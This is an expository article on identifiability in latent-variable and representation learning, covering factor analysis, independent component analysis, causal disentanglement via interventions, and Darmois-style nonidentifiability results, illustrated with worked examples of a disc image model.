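# The identifiability of continuous latent representations and the meaning of their values

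## Latent variables and what it means to identify them

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain data. Psychologists, for example, explain scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. A neural network trained on photographs turns each picture into a list of numbers, and researchers often read those numbers as estimates of hidden causes, such as the pose of an object or the direction of the light. A latent variable is identifiable to the extent that the data can determine its value.

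Data usually do not fully determine continuous latent variables. Under broad assumptions, a model can separate several latent variables, so that each of its coordinates tracks exactly one of them. But the order of the variables remains arbitrary, and any invertible transformation of a single variable, whether a change of units or a nonlinear distortion, leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Two models can therefore describe the same data equally well and disagree about nearly every latent value.

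### Two models of the same disc

Suppose a computer program draws greyscale images of one disc on a black background. The images differ only in the disc's horizontal position *p*, which runs from 1 to 4 centimetres from the left edge of the frame, and its brightness *b*, which runs from 0.2 (dim) to 1 (white). For each image, the program picks *p* and *b* independently and uniformly over their ranges.

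The pair (*p*, *b*) is the latent vector, and each of its two numbers is a coordinate. The rendering step is the mixing function *f*, also called the generator or decoder, which maps latent values to observations. An encoder is a learned map from images back to latent values, and it is trained on the images alone.

Model A has the position in centimetres as its first coordinate and the brightness as its second. Model B has the brightness first and the cube of the position second. For three images they give these values:

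| Image | Disc | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm from the edge, brightness 0.8 | (1, 0.8) | (0.8, 1) |
| 2 | 2 cm from the edge, brightness 0.4 | (2, 0.4) | (0.4, 8) |
| 3 | 3 cm from the edge, brightness 0.6 | (3, 0.6) | (0.6, 27) |

Model B has its own mixing function and latent distribution. The mixing function takes the cube root of the second coordinate, position, before it draws the disc. The position coordinate runs from 1 to 64, and half of its values fall below 15.6, the cube of 2.5. The cube root exactly undoes this crowding, so the two models produce the same images with the same frequencies, and no collection of images, however large, can distinguish them.

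Their latent values still differ. In Model A, the disc moves in equal steps from image to image, but in Model B the steps are 7 and 19. Anyone who treated Model B's coordinate as a distance would conclude that the second move was almost three times as long as the first.

*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) gives the general recipe for constructing models like Model B. For any invertible map *v* on the latent space, we can replace the latent vector *z* with *v*⁻¹(*z*) and the mixing function *f* with *f* ∘ *v*, which means "first *v*, then *f*". The new model generates *f*(*v*(*v*⁻¹(*z*))), which equals *f*(*z*), the original image. For Model B, *v*⁻¹ sends (*p*, *b*) to (*b*, *p*³). This *v* is a diffeomorphism, a smooth invertible map whose inverse is also smooth, and most theorems in the field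 concern such maps. Whether the new model is a permissible rival depends on which mixing functions and latent distributions were allowed at the start.

### The classical definition

In statistics, a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ, is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the data. Formally, P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂.

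Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the definition with a coin. If θ is the probability of heads, the model is identifiable, because the long-run share of heads is θ. A computer could also simulate the coin by drawing a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. It is about 84 per cent whether μ and σ are both 1 or both 5, so the ratio is identifiable but the pair (μ, σ) is not.

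The same definition applies to the disc models if θ stands for the mixing function and the latent distribution together. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, group all parameters that give the same data distribution into an equivalence class, and call a model strongly identifiable when each class has only one member. Models A and B are in the same class, so a family that contains both is not strongly identifiable.

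All of this assumes unlimited data. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, calls identifiability a "population notion", meaning that we reason as if we knew the exact distribution of the observations. This separates uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that would remain however much data we had. Six heads in ten tosses are compatible with a fair coin and with many unfair ones. More tosses will narrow that range, but they will never separate μ from σ.

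Negative identifiability results carry over to practice, because if unlimited data cannot distinguish two models, a finite sample cannot either. Positive results carry over less well, because they guarantee recovery only in the limit of unlimited data, and usually only if training reaches the best possible fit. In *Position*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) count the near-absence of finite-sample analysis among the main gaps between theory and practice.

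### Classes of transformations

Since strong identifiability is rare, most theorems specify how much ambiguity remains. The latents are identified up to a class of transformations if, for any two models that fit the data equally well, some *h* in the class gives *z*′ = *h*(*z*) for every image, where *z* and *z*′ are the latent vectors that the two models assign to that image. A smaller class makes a stronger theorem. The class must contain the inverse of each member and the result of applying any two members in turn. Without the inverses, model A could be equivalent to model B while B was not equivalent to A.

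Here are the standard classes, roughly from coarse to fine, with one member of each applied to image 2, for which *p* = 2 and *b* = 0.4:

| Class | Example for the disc | Values for image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | (*pb*, *b*) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Invertible linear map | (*p* + *b*, *p* − *b*) | (2.4, 1.6) |
| Rotation | (0.6*p* − 0.8*b*, 0.8*p* + 0.6*b*) | (0.88, 1.84) |
| Coordinate-wise reparameterisation with permutation | (*b*, *p*³) | (0.4, 8) |
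| Scaling with permutation | (100*b*, 10*p*) | (40, 20) |
| Identity | (*p*, *b*) | (2, 0.4) |

Identification up to any invertible map guarantees only that no information is lost. Reizinger and colleagues mention colour as an everyday example. Red-green-blue and hue-saturation-value coordinates describe the same colours, yet hue depends on red, green and blue together. A linear map makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of the old ones. Many theorems also allow a constant offset, which makes the map affine. Rotations are the linear maps that turn the latent space without changing any distances.

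A coordinate-wise reparameterisation applies a separate invertible function to each coordinate, without mixing them, and a permutation can also change their order. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write this as *z*′ⱼ = ψⱼ(*z*_π(j)), where π is the reordering and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of one number. Model B is related to Model A in exactly this way. If every ψⱼ only multiplies by a non-zero constant, the remaining ambiguity is scaling with permutation, so the coordinates can differ only in their order, units and possibly sign. If only the identity is allowed, the latent variables are determined uniquely.

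Some classes on this list contain others, but the linear and coordinate-wise classes only overlap. Every rotation is linear, and every scaling with permutation is both linear and coordinate-wise. A linear map can return the sum *p* + *b*, which is not coordinate-wise because it mixes position with brightness, while a coordinate-wise map can return *p*³, which is not linear. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this difference with an electrical circuit whose hidden factors are temperature, resistance, current and voltage. One encoder returns the cube of the resistance and similarly distorted versions of the other three factors, each in its own coordinate. Another multiplies all four factors by a matrix, so every coordinate is a blend of them.

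Under a theorem of linear recovery, equal steps of the disc remain equal steps in the latent space, but no single coordinate need track brightness. A theorem of coordinate-wise recovery guarantees such a coordinate, but the size of a step along it means little. Confusing the two kinds of recovery causes practical problems. A common score for identifiability, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each learned coordinate with one true factor and averages the correlations. Joshi and colleagues prove that this score can approach 1 for an encoder that blends the factors, if the factors are strongly correlated.

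Some results identify latents only in groups, not individually. Lachapelle and colleagues consider images of two balls moving in a plane, where the four latents are the horizontal and vertical positions of each ball. Their theorem separates one ball's position from the other's, but the two numbers recovered for each ball may be in any coordinate system, including a curved one.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

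The definition above compares one model with another, but scientists usually want to compare a model with the world. The two comparisons can give different results. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives them separate names.

Statistical identifiability is consistency across training runs. A representation is statistically identifiable up to a class of functions if any two encoders *e* and *e*′ that achieve the lowest possible expected loss satisfy *e* = *h* ∘ *e*′ for some *h* in the class. Structural identifiability instead compares the encoder with the variables *u* that generated the data. It requires every such encoder *e* to satisfy *h* ∘ *e* = *u* for some *h* in the class. Both definitions allow a tolerance ε, so a near match can count as near-identifiability.

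Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because if *h* ∘ *e* and *h*′ ∘ *e*′ both equal *u*, then *e* = *h*⁻¹ ∘ *h*′ ∘ *e*′.

The converse fails, as Nelson and colleagues show with the textbook case of fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Suppose *y* equals *x*² plus noise, with *x* spread evenly between 0 and 1. Given unlimited data, every analyst who uses least squares gets the same line, *y* = *x* − 1/6. This is the straight line closest to the curve, which is a real fact about the data, but it isn't the curve itself.

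The same distinction applies to the disc. If a training recipe always produced the coordinates (*p* + *b*, *p* − *b*), any two runs would match exactly, yet neither coordinate would be position or brightness, even after rescaling. The recipe would be responsible for this outcome, not the images, since Model A fits the images just as well. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a coordinate stands for something in the world. However, anyone can check for it by training twice, as researchers have done with language models. Checking for the structural kind of agreement requires access to *u*, which is normally unavailable outside simulations.

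It is also unclear what *u* is supposed to be. Xi and Bloem-Reddy point out that anyone who speaks of recovering the true latents must believe that those variables are objectively real and that the model family contains the process that made the data. They prefer to ask whether the ambiguity affects the task at hand. Their caution has some force, because a structural claim is always relative to a chosen description of the process. In the circuit, voltage is current times resistance, and resistance follows from temperature, so the four measurable factors have only two degrees of freedom, and temperature and current describe the circuit as completely as all four do. Even for the disc, the images don't determine whether position should increase from left to right or from right to left.

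### The limit moves with the assumptions

Under a broad middle range of assumptions, the latent variables can be recovered up to their order and a separate transformation of each coordinate. Under weaker assumptions, less can be recovered. Suppose the images are independent samples with no time order or accompanying information, and the mixing function may be any smooth invertible map. Then position and brightness cannot be separated even if they are independent, because a model can fit perfectly when every one of its coordinates blends the two. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this case seriously unidentifiable.

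Stronger assumptions about the mixing function or the latent distribution reduce the ambiguity. Wu restricts both, assuming that the mixing function consists of finitely many affine pieces, as in many neural networks, and that the latents follow a mixture of normal distributions. Under further conditions that rule out coincidental symmetries, the latents are identified up to an affine map without any labels. If the coordinates are also independent within each mixture component, only their order, scale and a constant shift remain undetermined. Xi and Bloem-Reddy identify the latents exactly in some flexible nonlinear models, for instance by fixing the latent distributions in advance and using data from several distinct environments.

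A single framework can produce several of these outcomes. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies networks that learn to classify inputs whose labels depend on some number of independent directions in the latent space. If the network's representation has at least that many dimensions, the part of it that affects the classification is a linear function of the true latents. Each unit carries one latent, up to order and a positive scale factor, if the latents are also non-negative and sparse, the dimensions match exactly, and the network's activations are non-negative, normalised in variance and as small as possible.

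Even linear recovery generally fails when the representation has too few dimensions, because the best encoder has to distort the latent space to fit it in. Zhou and Klindt checked this in simulations with eight relevant directions. A nonlinear encoder fitted the labels better than a linear one at two, four and six dimensions, and both fitted them almost perfectly at eight and ten.

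## Linear mixing: recovery up to order, sign and scale

Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that a transformation of a latent-variable model's latent space is undetectable if and only if it is compatible with both the allowed mixing functions and the allowed latent distributions.

Write *F* for the set of allowed mixing functions and *P* for the set of allowed latent distributions, also called priors. Any two mixing functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ in *F* define a transformation *f*₂⁻¹ ∘ *f*₁, which generates an observation with the first and decodes it with the second. Let *T*(*F*) contain every transformation of this form. Let *T*(*P*) contain every invertible transformation that turns one distribution in *P* into another, or into itself. The undetectable transformations are then

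*T*(*F*) ∩ *T*(*P*).

If *f*₂⁻¹ ∘ *f*₁ also turns the prior *P*₁ into the prior *P*₂, the two models produce identical data for the same reason as Models A and B of the disc. Conversely, if two models produce identical data, *f*₂⁻¹ ∘ *f*₁, which applies the second model's encoder to the first model's output, must turn *P*₁ into *P*₂.

In the disc example, the map from (*p*, *b*) to (*b*, *p*³) belongs to *T*(*F*) if the mixing function is allowed to take a cube root before drawing the disc. It belongs to *T*(*P*) if the position coordinate is allowed to have the crowded distribution of Model B. Forbidding either the cube root or the crowded distribution rules out Model B.

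The rule requires three assumptions. Every mixing function must be injective, meaning that it never sends two latent vectors to the same observation, since otherwise *f*₂⁻¹ would not exist. All the mixing functions must have the same set of possible outputs. If the model includes noise, the noise must have a fixed distribution, and two models must produce the same distribution of observations with the noise exactly when they do so without it. Additive noise with a suitable known distribution meets this last condition, but most models of discrete observations do not. For example, if a continuous latent variable sets the probability of a yes-or-no answer, we can learn only the average probability from the answers, not how it varies.

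When the mixing functions are invertible matrices, *T*(*F*) contains only invertible linear maps, which excludes the cube and every other curved distortion. The prior determines how much of the linear ambiguity remains.

### Factor analysis leaves a rotation

Factor analysis is the classical model for explaining test scores by a few abilities. It assumes *x* = *Az* + noise, where *A* is an unknown matrix and the factors *z* are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The model fixes this prior, so *T*(*P*) contains only transformations that leave it unchanged. A linear map *R* changes the factors' covariance matrix from the identity to *RR*ᵀ, so *RR*ᵀ must equal the identity. The maps with this property are the rotations, possibly combined with a reflection.

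A rotation can completely change the interpretation of a factor. If someone's two factor values are (1, 2), the rotation (0.6*z*₁ − 0.8*z*₂, 0.8*z*₁ + 0.6*z*₂) changes them to (−1, 2). The person was one standard deviation above average on the first factor and is now one below, yet both solutions fit the test scores equally well.

Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the problem by counting equations. A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its means and covariances. With ten observed variables, ten factors and no noise, the covariance matrix has 55 distinct entries, but the mixing matrix has 100 unknown ones. The difference, 45, is the number of parameters needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions.

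Factor analysis has no scaling ambiguity because its prior fixes each factor's variance at 1, and multiplying a factor by 10 would raise its variance to 100. The modeller chooses this variance, so the test scores do not determine each factor's unit of one standard deviation.

### Independent component analysis leaves order, sign and scale

In *Independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) introduce the alternative with the example of two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the aim is to recover the voices without knowing the weights. In symbols, *x* = *As*, where *x* contains the recordings, *A* is an unknown invertible matrix of weights, and *s* contains the voices, or sources, which are assumed to be independent. Unlike factor analysis, independent component analysis (ICA) requires the sources to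 be non-Gaussian but puts no other restriction on each source's distribution.

Take Hyvärinen and Oja's mixing matrix, whose first row is (2, 3) and second row (2, 1). The microphones then record *x*₁ = 2*s*₁ + 3*s*₂ and *x*₂ = 2*s*₁ + *s*₂. At a moment when the sources are (1.5, −0.5), the recordings are (1.5, 2.5). Several other models give the same recordings:

| Change to the model | Rows of the mixing matrix | Sources | Recordings |
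|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3), (2, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| First source × 10, its column ÷ 10 | (0.2, 3), (0.2, 1) | (15, −0.5) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| Sources and columns swapped | (3, 2), (1, 2) | (−0.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 2.5) |
| Both of these, with the sign of the first source reversed | (3, −0.2), (1, −0.2) | (−0.5, −15) | (1.5, 2.5) |

The agreement holds at every moment, since 0.2 × 10*s*₁ always equals 2*s*₁. A loud voice reaching both microphones faintly is therefore indistinguishable from a quiet voice reaching them strongly. Practitioners usually set the variance of every source to 1, which fixes each source's size but not its sign. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this choice of variance a "mere convention", because the real variance remains unknown.

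The theory of ICA rules out every linear ambiguity except order, sign and scale. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) framed the method as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components as independent as possible. Xi and Bloem-Reddy credit Comon with the theorem that only permutations and scalings turn independent non-Gaussian sources into other independent sources. In their notation, *T*(*F*) contains all invertible matrices, and the prior excludes all rotations except those that only reorder the sources or flip their signs.

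### Why a rotation becomes detectable

If two sources are uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives them mean 0 and variance 1, their joint values fill a square. The matrix above turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges run along the matrix's columns, (2, 2) and (3, 1). With enough data, a scatter plot shows those directions. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance instead form a round cloud with no edges or preferred directions.

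Covariances alone do not reveal this difference. A linear transformation, known as whitening, can always make the recordings uncorrelated with variance 1, and the whitened recordings then differ from the sources only by a rotation. Principal component analysis, an older method that also finds uncorrelated components, cannot determine that rotation. Comon writes that it imposes independence only "up to the second order".

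Uncorrelated components are not necessarily independent. Rotating the two uniform sources by 45 degrees gives *y*₁ = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2 and *y*₂ = (*s*₂ − *s*₁)/√2, which are uncorrelated. But when *y*₁ reaches its largest value, √6, both sources must be at their maximum, so *y*₂ must be 0. The rotated components are therefore dependent, so they cannot be the original sources.

Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the general result for sources with smooth densities. With two sources the argument takes a few lines. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the logarithms of the source densities, and rotate the whitened sources by an angle θ. If the rotated components *y*₁ and *y*₂ are independent too, their joint log-density is a function of *y*₁ plus a function of *y*₂, so differentiating it once by each variable gives zero. Working out that derivative in terms of the sources yields

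sin θ cos θ [*g*₁″(*s*₁) − *g*₂″(*s*₂)] = 0 for all *s*₁ and *s*₂.

This holds if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or reverses their signs. Otherwise the bracket must be zero everywhere. Since *s*₁ and *s*₂ vary separately, *g*₁″ and *g*₂″ must then equal the same constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, and only Gaussian variables have log-densities of that shape.

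This also explains why ICA works with one Gaussian source. If *s*₂ is Gaussian and *s*₁ is not, *g*₂″ is constant but *g*₁″ varies, so the bracket is non-zero somewhere and the angle must still be a multiple of 90 degrees. Two Gaussian sources can mix with each other at any angle. Densities with sharp edges, such as the uniform, need a more general argument. *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) traces the separability conditions of ICA to a theorem from 1953. The theorem states that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

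Many ICA algorithms search for the least Gaussian directions in the data, because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than its parts. One measure is kurtosis, which for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average fourth power minus 3. It is −1.2 for each uniform source, −0.6 for the 45-degree mixture and 0 for a Gaussian. When the sources are closer to Gaussian, kurtosis varies less with direction, so finding the correct direction takes more data.

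Gaussian sources can still be separated if their variances change by different factors between two datasets with the same mixing. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) uses this condition to recover latents up to order and scale. Suppose the variances are (1, 1) in one dataset and (4, 1) in the other. A 45-degree rotation keeps the components uncorrelated in the first dataset but gives them a covariance of 1.5 in the second, which reveals the rotation. Xi and Bloem-Reddy's rule also covers this case, because an undetectable transformation has to be compatible with the priors of every dataset, so adding a dataset can reduce the ambiguity but not increase it.

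### Latents that cause one another

Useful latent variables are often dependent. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sink and a mirror, which tend to appear in the same photographs. The paper replaces the assumption of independence with the requirement that an experiment could change each variable separately.

In the model, each latent is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own independent noise, and the causal arrows never form a loop. The observations are a linear function *x* = *Gz* of the latents, with at least as many observed variables as latents and a matrix *G* that loses no information. The data come from one context without interventions and several with interventions, each of which changes the equation of a single latent. *G* is the same in every context, and researchers do not need to know which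 latent an intervention targets.

A soft intervention changes how a latent depends on its direct causes. A perfect intervention removes that dependence but leaves the latent random. A do-intervention sets the latent to a fixed value.

The ordinary context on its own says nothing about the causal relations. Squires and colleagues show this with two latents, where *z*₂ causes *z*₁:

*z*₁ = −*z*₂ + ε₁, *z*₂ = ε₂, *x*₁ = −2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, *x*₂ = 2*z*₁ − *z*₂.

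Substituting the first two equations into the others gives *x*₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and *x*₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂. A model whose latents are ε₁ and ε₂, with no causal link between them, therefore fits perfectly too. Non-Gaussian noise would not help, because ICA would recover ε₁ and ε₂, not *z*₁ and *z*₂. An intervention on *z*₂ alone would not help either. If it lowers the variance of ε₂ from 1 to 1/4, the variance of *x*₁ falls from 20 to 8 in both models.

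A perfect intervention on *z*₁ does eliminate the rival. Suppose it replaces the first equation with *z*₁ = ε₁. Then *x*₁ = −2ε₁ + 2ε₂ and *x*₂ = 2ε₁ − ε₂, and with noise variances of 1, the variance of *x*₁ is 8 and the covariance is −6. In the rival model, a perfect intervention can only change the variance of one latent. If it changes the first, the variance of *x*₁ is at least 16, not 8. If it changes the second, a variance of 8 for *x*₁ requires a covariance of −7, not −6.

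Squires and colleagues turn this idea into a general procedure. They compute the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) in every context and subtract the ordinary context's matrix from each of the others. The difference has rank one if the intervention targeted a latent without causes, and rank two otherwise, so latents without causes are recognisable, and each supplies a direction in the observed data. They then remove the directions already found and look for another difference whose rank has dropped to one. The latent targeted in that context must be one whose causes they have already processed. Repeating this step recovers which latents are ancestors of which.

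The last step, disentangling each latent from its ancestors, requires perfect interventions. A perfect intervention cuts a latent off from its causes and leaves only its own noise in its equation, so in that context the latent equals its noise up to scale.

The main theorem is that one perfect intervention on each latent, together with the ordinary context, determines the causal graph, the mixing matrix and the latents up to order and scale. Squires and colleagues remove the scale ambiguity by requiring the largest entry in each row of the (pseudo)inverse of *G* to equal 1, which is again a convention. The result uses only covariances, so it holds for Gaussian noise. In the worst case, one intervention per latent is also necessary, because if even one latent is not intervened on, some models cannot be distinguished from alternatives like the one above.

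With one soft intervention on each latent, Squires and colleagues recover only the ancestor relations, not the direct causal links. Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal (2024) prove in *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* that, with non-Gaussian noise, no number of soft interventions determines all the parameters. With perfect interventions, however, they extend the positive theorem to models with more latents than observed variables. The extended theorem identifies the parameters but not the individual latent values. With three latents and two measurements, for example, even someone who knew the mixing matrix exactly could not work out the three values behind a given observation.

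The positive theorem requires interventions that are selective and complete, which is hard to guarantee outside a simulation. Squires and colleagues suggest exposing cells to small molecules, but each molecule would have to disrupt exactly one mechanism, and they concede that many will not. They also fitted their model to gene-expression data from 90,000 lung cancer cells, treating ten mutations of one gene as interventions. They then simulated new data from the fitted model and recovered its parameters, using sample sizes of one million to 100 million. This supports the algorithm, but because the simulated data came from the model itself, it doesn't show whether real mutations act on single latents.

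### Nonlinear mixing of linear Gaussian latents

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, drop the assumption of linear mixing. Their mixing function may be any injective, differentiable map that embeds the latent space in the space of observations, such as the rendering of an image. But they assume more about the latents, which must follow a linear causal model with Gaussian noise. At least one intervention must again target each latent, though the targets may be unknown. If all the interventions are perfect, the latents and their causal graph are identified up to order and scale, as under linear mixing.

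The proof compares the probability density of an observation with and without an intervention. A nonlinear mixing function stretches some regions of the latent space and compresses others, but this distorts the density of the observations in the same way in every context, so the distortion cancels in the ratio of two densities. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic, so the logarithm of the ratio is a quadratic function of the latents. For an intervention on one latent, the quadratic part of this function has rank one or two, like the differences between precision matrices in the linear case. Buchholz and colleagues use the shape of these functions to show that any two solutions differ by a linear map. They can then apply the theorem of Squires and colleagues to the remaining linear problem.

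No nonlinear ambiguity remains, even though the mixing function is nonlinear. Replacing a latent by its cube would be undetectable if the prior were unrestricted, but the cube of a Gaussian variable is not Gaussian, so the assumed prior excludes it. Equal steps along a recovered coordinate therefore correspond to equal steps of the true latent only if the true latents are Gaussian and linearly related. Buchholz and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the theorem fails if the noise may have any distribution.

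They also test the other assumptions:

- With imperfect interventions (their term for soft ones), the latents are identified only up to a linear map. The ancestor relations are recoverable if every intervention changes more than the noise of a latent that has causes.
- If all the interventions change only the noise of such latents, every causal graph is compatible with the data.
- Do-interventions do not guarantee even linear recovery. They confine the latents to a thin slice of the space, where the density ratio is undefined. Under the narrower assumption of polynomial mixing, Squires and colleagues note, do-interventions are enough.

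Buchholz and colleagues trained a network to distinguish ordinary samples from samples with an intervention, and gave its last layer the quadratic form that the theory predicts. On images of five balls, whose ten coordinates influenced one another, the mean correlation coefficient between the learned and true latents was 0.94, compared with 0.31 for a variational autoencoder, a standard generative model trained without this structure. The method worked well only when the interventions also shifted the mean of their targets. Without a shift, the latents are still identifiable in theory, but training often failed to find the best solution.

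More recently, *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) relaxes the requirement of perfect interventions and replaces the linear latent model with one that has additive noise and allows nonlinear causal effects. Its theorem shows that the whole causal graph can be recovered from sufficiently varied environments, but each latent may remain mixed with certain of its direct causes. A coordinate therefore may not track a single variable even when the graph is correct.

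Even when the causal relations are known, the latents and the mixing matrix must still be estimated from limited, noisy data. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) focuses on this problem and takes both the causal graph and the intervention targets as given.

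## Nonlinear mixing: recovery up to order and a separate transformation of each coordinate

With linear mixing, the data determine independent non-Gaussian latents up to order, sign and scale. This fails when the mixing function can be any diffeomorphism and the latents can follow any distributions, because independent latents can be mixed into new variables that are also independent. Recovering individual coordinates requires further information, such as a label for each observation, interventions on the latents, or the knowledge that each latent affects only some of the observed variables. Even with this information, each coordinate is usually recovered only up to its own unknown transformation.

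### Independent blends

The basic construction goes back to Georges Darmois in the early 1950s, as Hyvärinen and colleagues recount. For any two continuous random variables *x*₁ and *x*₂, define

*g*(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(*x*₂ < ξ₂ | *x*₁ = ξ₁).

This conditional distribution function gives a rank. If *g* is 0.3 for some observation, then 30 per cent of the observations with the same *x*₁ have a smaller *x*₂. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 within each such group, so *g* has the same uniform distribution for every value of *x*₁. It is therefore independent of *x*₁, even though it is computed from both variables.

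The images of the disc show what this does to latent variables. Rescale position and brightness to run from 0 to 1, with *s*₁ = (*p* − 1)/3 and *s*₂ = (*b* − 0.2)/0.8. Both are uniform and independent. A rival pair of latents takes three steps:

1. Choose a blend as the first component, for instance the sum *m* = *s*₁ + *s*₂.
2. Rank each image by brightness among the images with the same sum. If *m* is at most 1, *s*₂ is uniform between 0 and *m*, so the rank is *g* = *s*₂/*m*. If *m* is larger, *s*₂ is uniform between *m* − 1 and 1, so *g* = (*s*₂ − *m* + 1)/(2 − *m*).
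3. Replace the sum by its own rank among all images, which is *m*²/2 up to *m* = 1 and 1 − (2 − *m*)²/2 beyond it.

| Image | Position and brightness, rescaled | Sum | Rival latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | (0.28, 1) |
| 2 | (0.33, 0.25) | 0.58 | (0.17, 0.43) |
| 3 | (0.67, 0.5) | 1.17 | (0.65, 0.40) |

The rival latents are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, like the originals. A mixing function that first converts them back to position and brightness produces the same images with the same frequencies. But neither rival coordinate tracks position or brightness, and transforming each coordinate separately would not fix this.

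*On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how to construct families of them. A journal version with further results followed in 1999. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable could count as an independent component, since Darmois's construction works with *x*₁ itself as the first component. In the two-microphone example, the first recording would count as a source even though it contains both voices.

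Non-Gaussianity does not help, because a rank can be converted into a variable with any distribution. The rival latents can therefore have exactly the same distributions as the original latents.

### A rotation that depends on the radius

The rival latents above have a crease where the sum equals 1. A second construction is smooth everywhere. Take two independent standard normal latents, let *r* be the distance of (*z*₁, *z*₂) from the origin, and rotate each point by the angle θ = (π/2)*r*²:

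*z*₁′ = *z*₁ cos θ − *z*₂ sin θ, *z*₂′ = *z*₁ sin θ + *z*₂ cos θ.

| Original point | Angle | New point |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0° | (0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0) | 22.5° | (0.46, 0.19) |
| (1, 0) | 90° | (0, 1) |
| (1.414, 0) | 180° | (−1.414, 0) |

The joint density of the two normal latents depends only on *r*, the distance from the origin. In polar coordinates, the map sends (*r*, φ) to (*r*, φ + θ(*r*)), so it rotates each circle around the origin by an angle that depends only on the radius. This preserves both *r* and area, so the new pair also consists of independent standard normal variables. Rotating each circle by −θ(*r*) undoes the map.

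All four original points lie on the first axis, where only *z*₁ changes. Their images lie on a spiral, so both new coordinates change along it, and *z*₁′ rises and then falls. In linear factor analysis, the undetectable rotation turns every point by the same angle. Here the angle depends on the radius, and any smooth function of *r*² could replace θ.

The same construction works when the latents are not normal. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) describes the general method, which is to convert each latent to a normal variable, rotate, and convert back. These maps preserve the prior, so they belong to *T*(*P*). If the mixing functions are smooth but otherwise unrestricted, the maps also belong to *T*(*F*).

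### Disentanglement without supervision

Unsupervised disentanglement means using a neural network to find the separate factors behind images without labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem against the hope, common among researchers around 2017, that this was possible. It then tests the leading methods.

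The theorem applies to two or more independent latents with a joint density. For any such latents, infinitely many invertible maps of the latent space leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. Suppose a method finds latents that match the true ones perfectly. The same images could have come from a model with the transformed latents, and the latents the method found would be completely entangled with respect to those. The method is given only images, so it cannot succeed in both cases.

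Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors. They compared six methods, all variational autoencoders whose training objective includes an extra term meant to encourage disentanglement. They ran each method at six strengths of that term, with 50 random seeds per strength, and used the same network architecture with ten latent dimensions throughout.

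The random seed and the strength of the extra term mattered more than the choice of method. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on other datasets. Strengthening the extra term mostly made the encoders' sampled latent values less correlated, as intended. But researchers usually take the encoder's mean output as the representation, and the coordinates of that mean generally became more correlated, except with one method that directly penalised this correlation. The experiments also provided no evidence that disentanglement lets a classifier learn from fewer examples.

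Part of the difficulty was measuring disentanglement. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, adds that different disentanglement scores do not always agree on which representations are disentangled.

These experiments are now dated, and they covered only methods that push the latents towards independence, a condition that Darmois's construction had already shown to be too weak to identify them. The theorem still holds, but it concerns arbitrary generative models. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a method could exploit if the method assumes that structure.

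Bounded ranges and independent support are not enough to identify latents up to order and a separate transformation of each coordinate, although Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan proposed in 2021 that they are. Independent support means that every combination of individually possible values is possible, so the latent vectors fill a box. The proposed result would have needed neither labels nor interventions.

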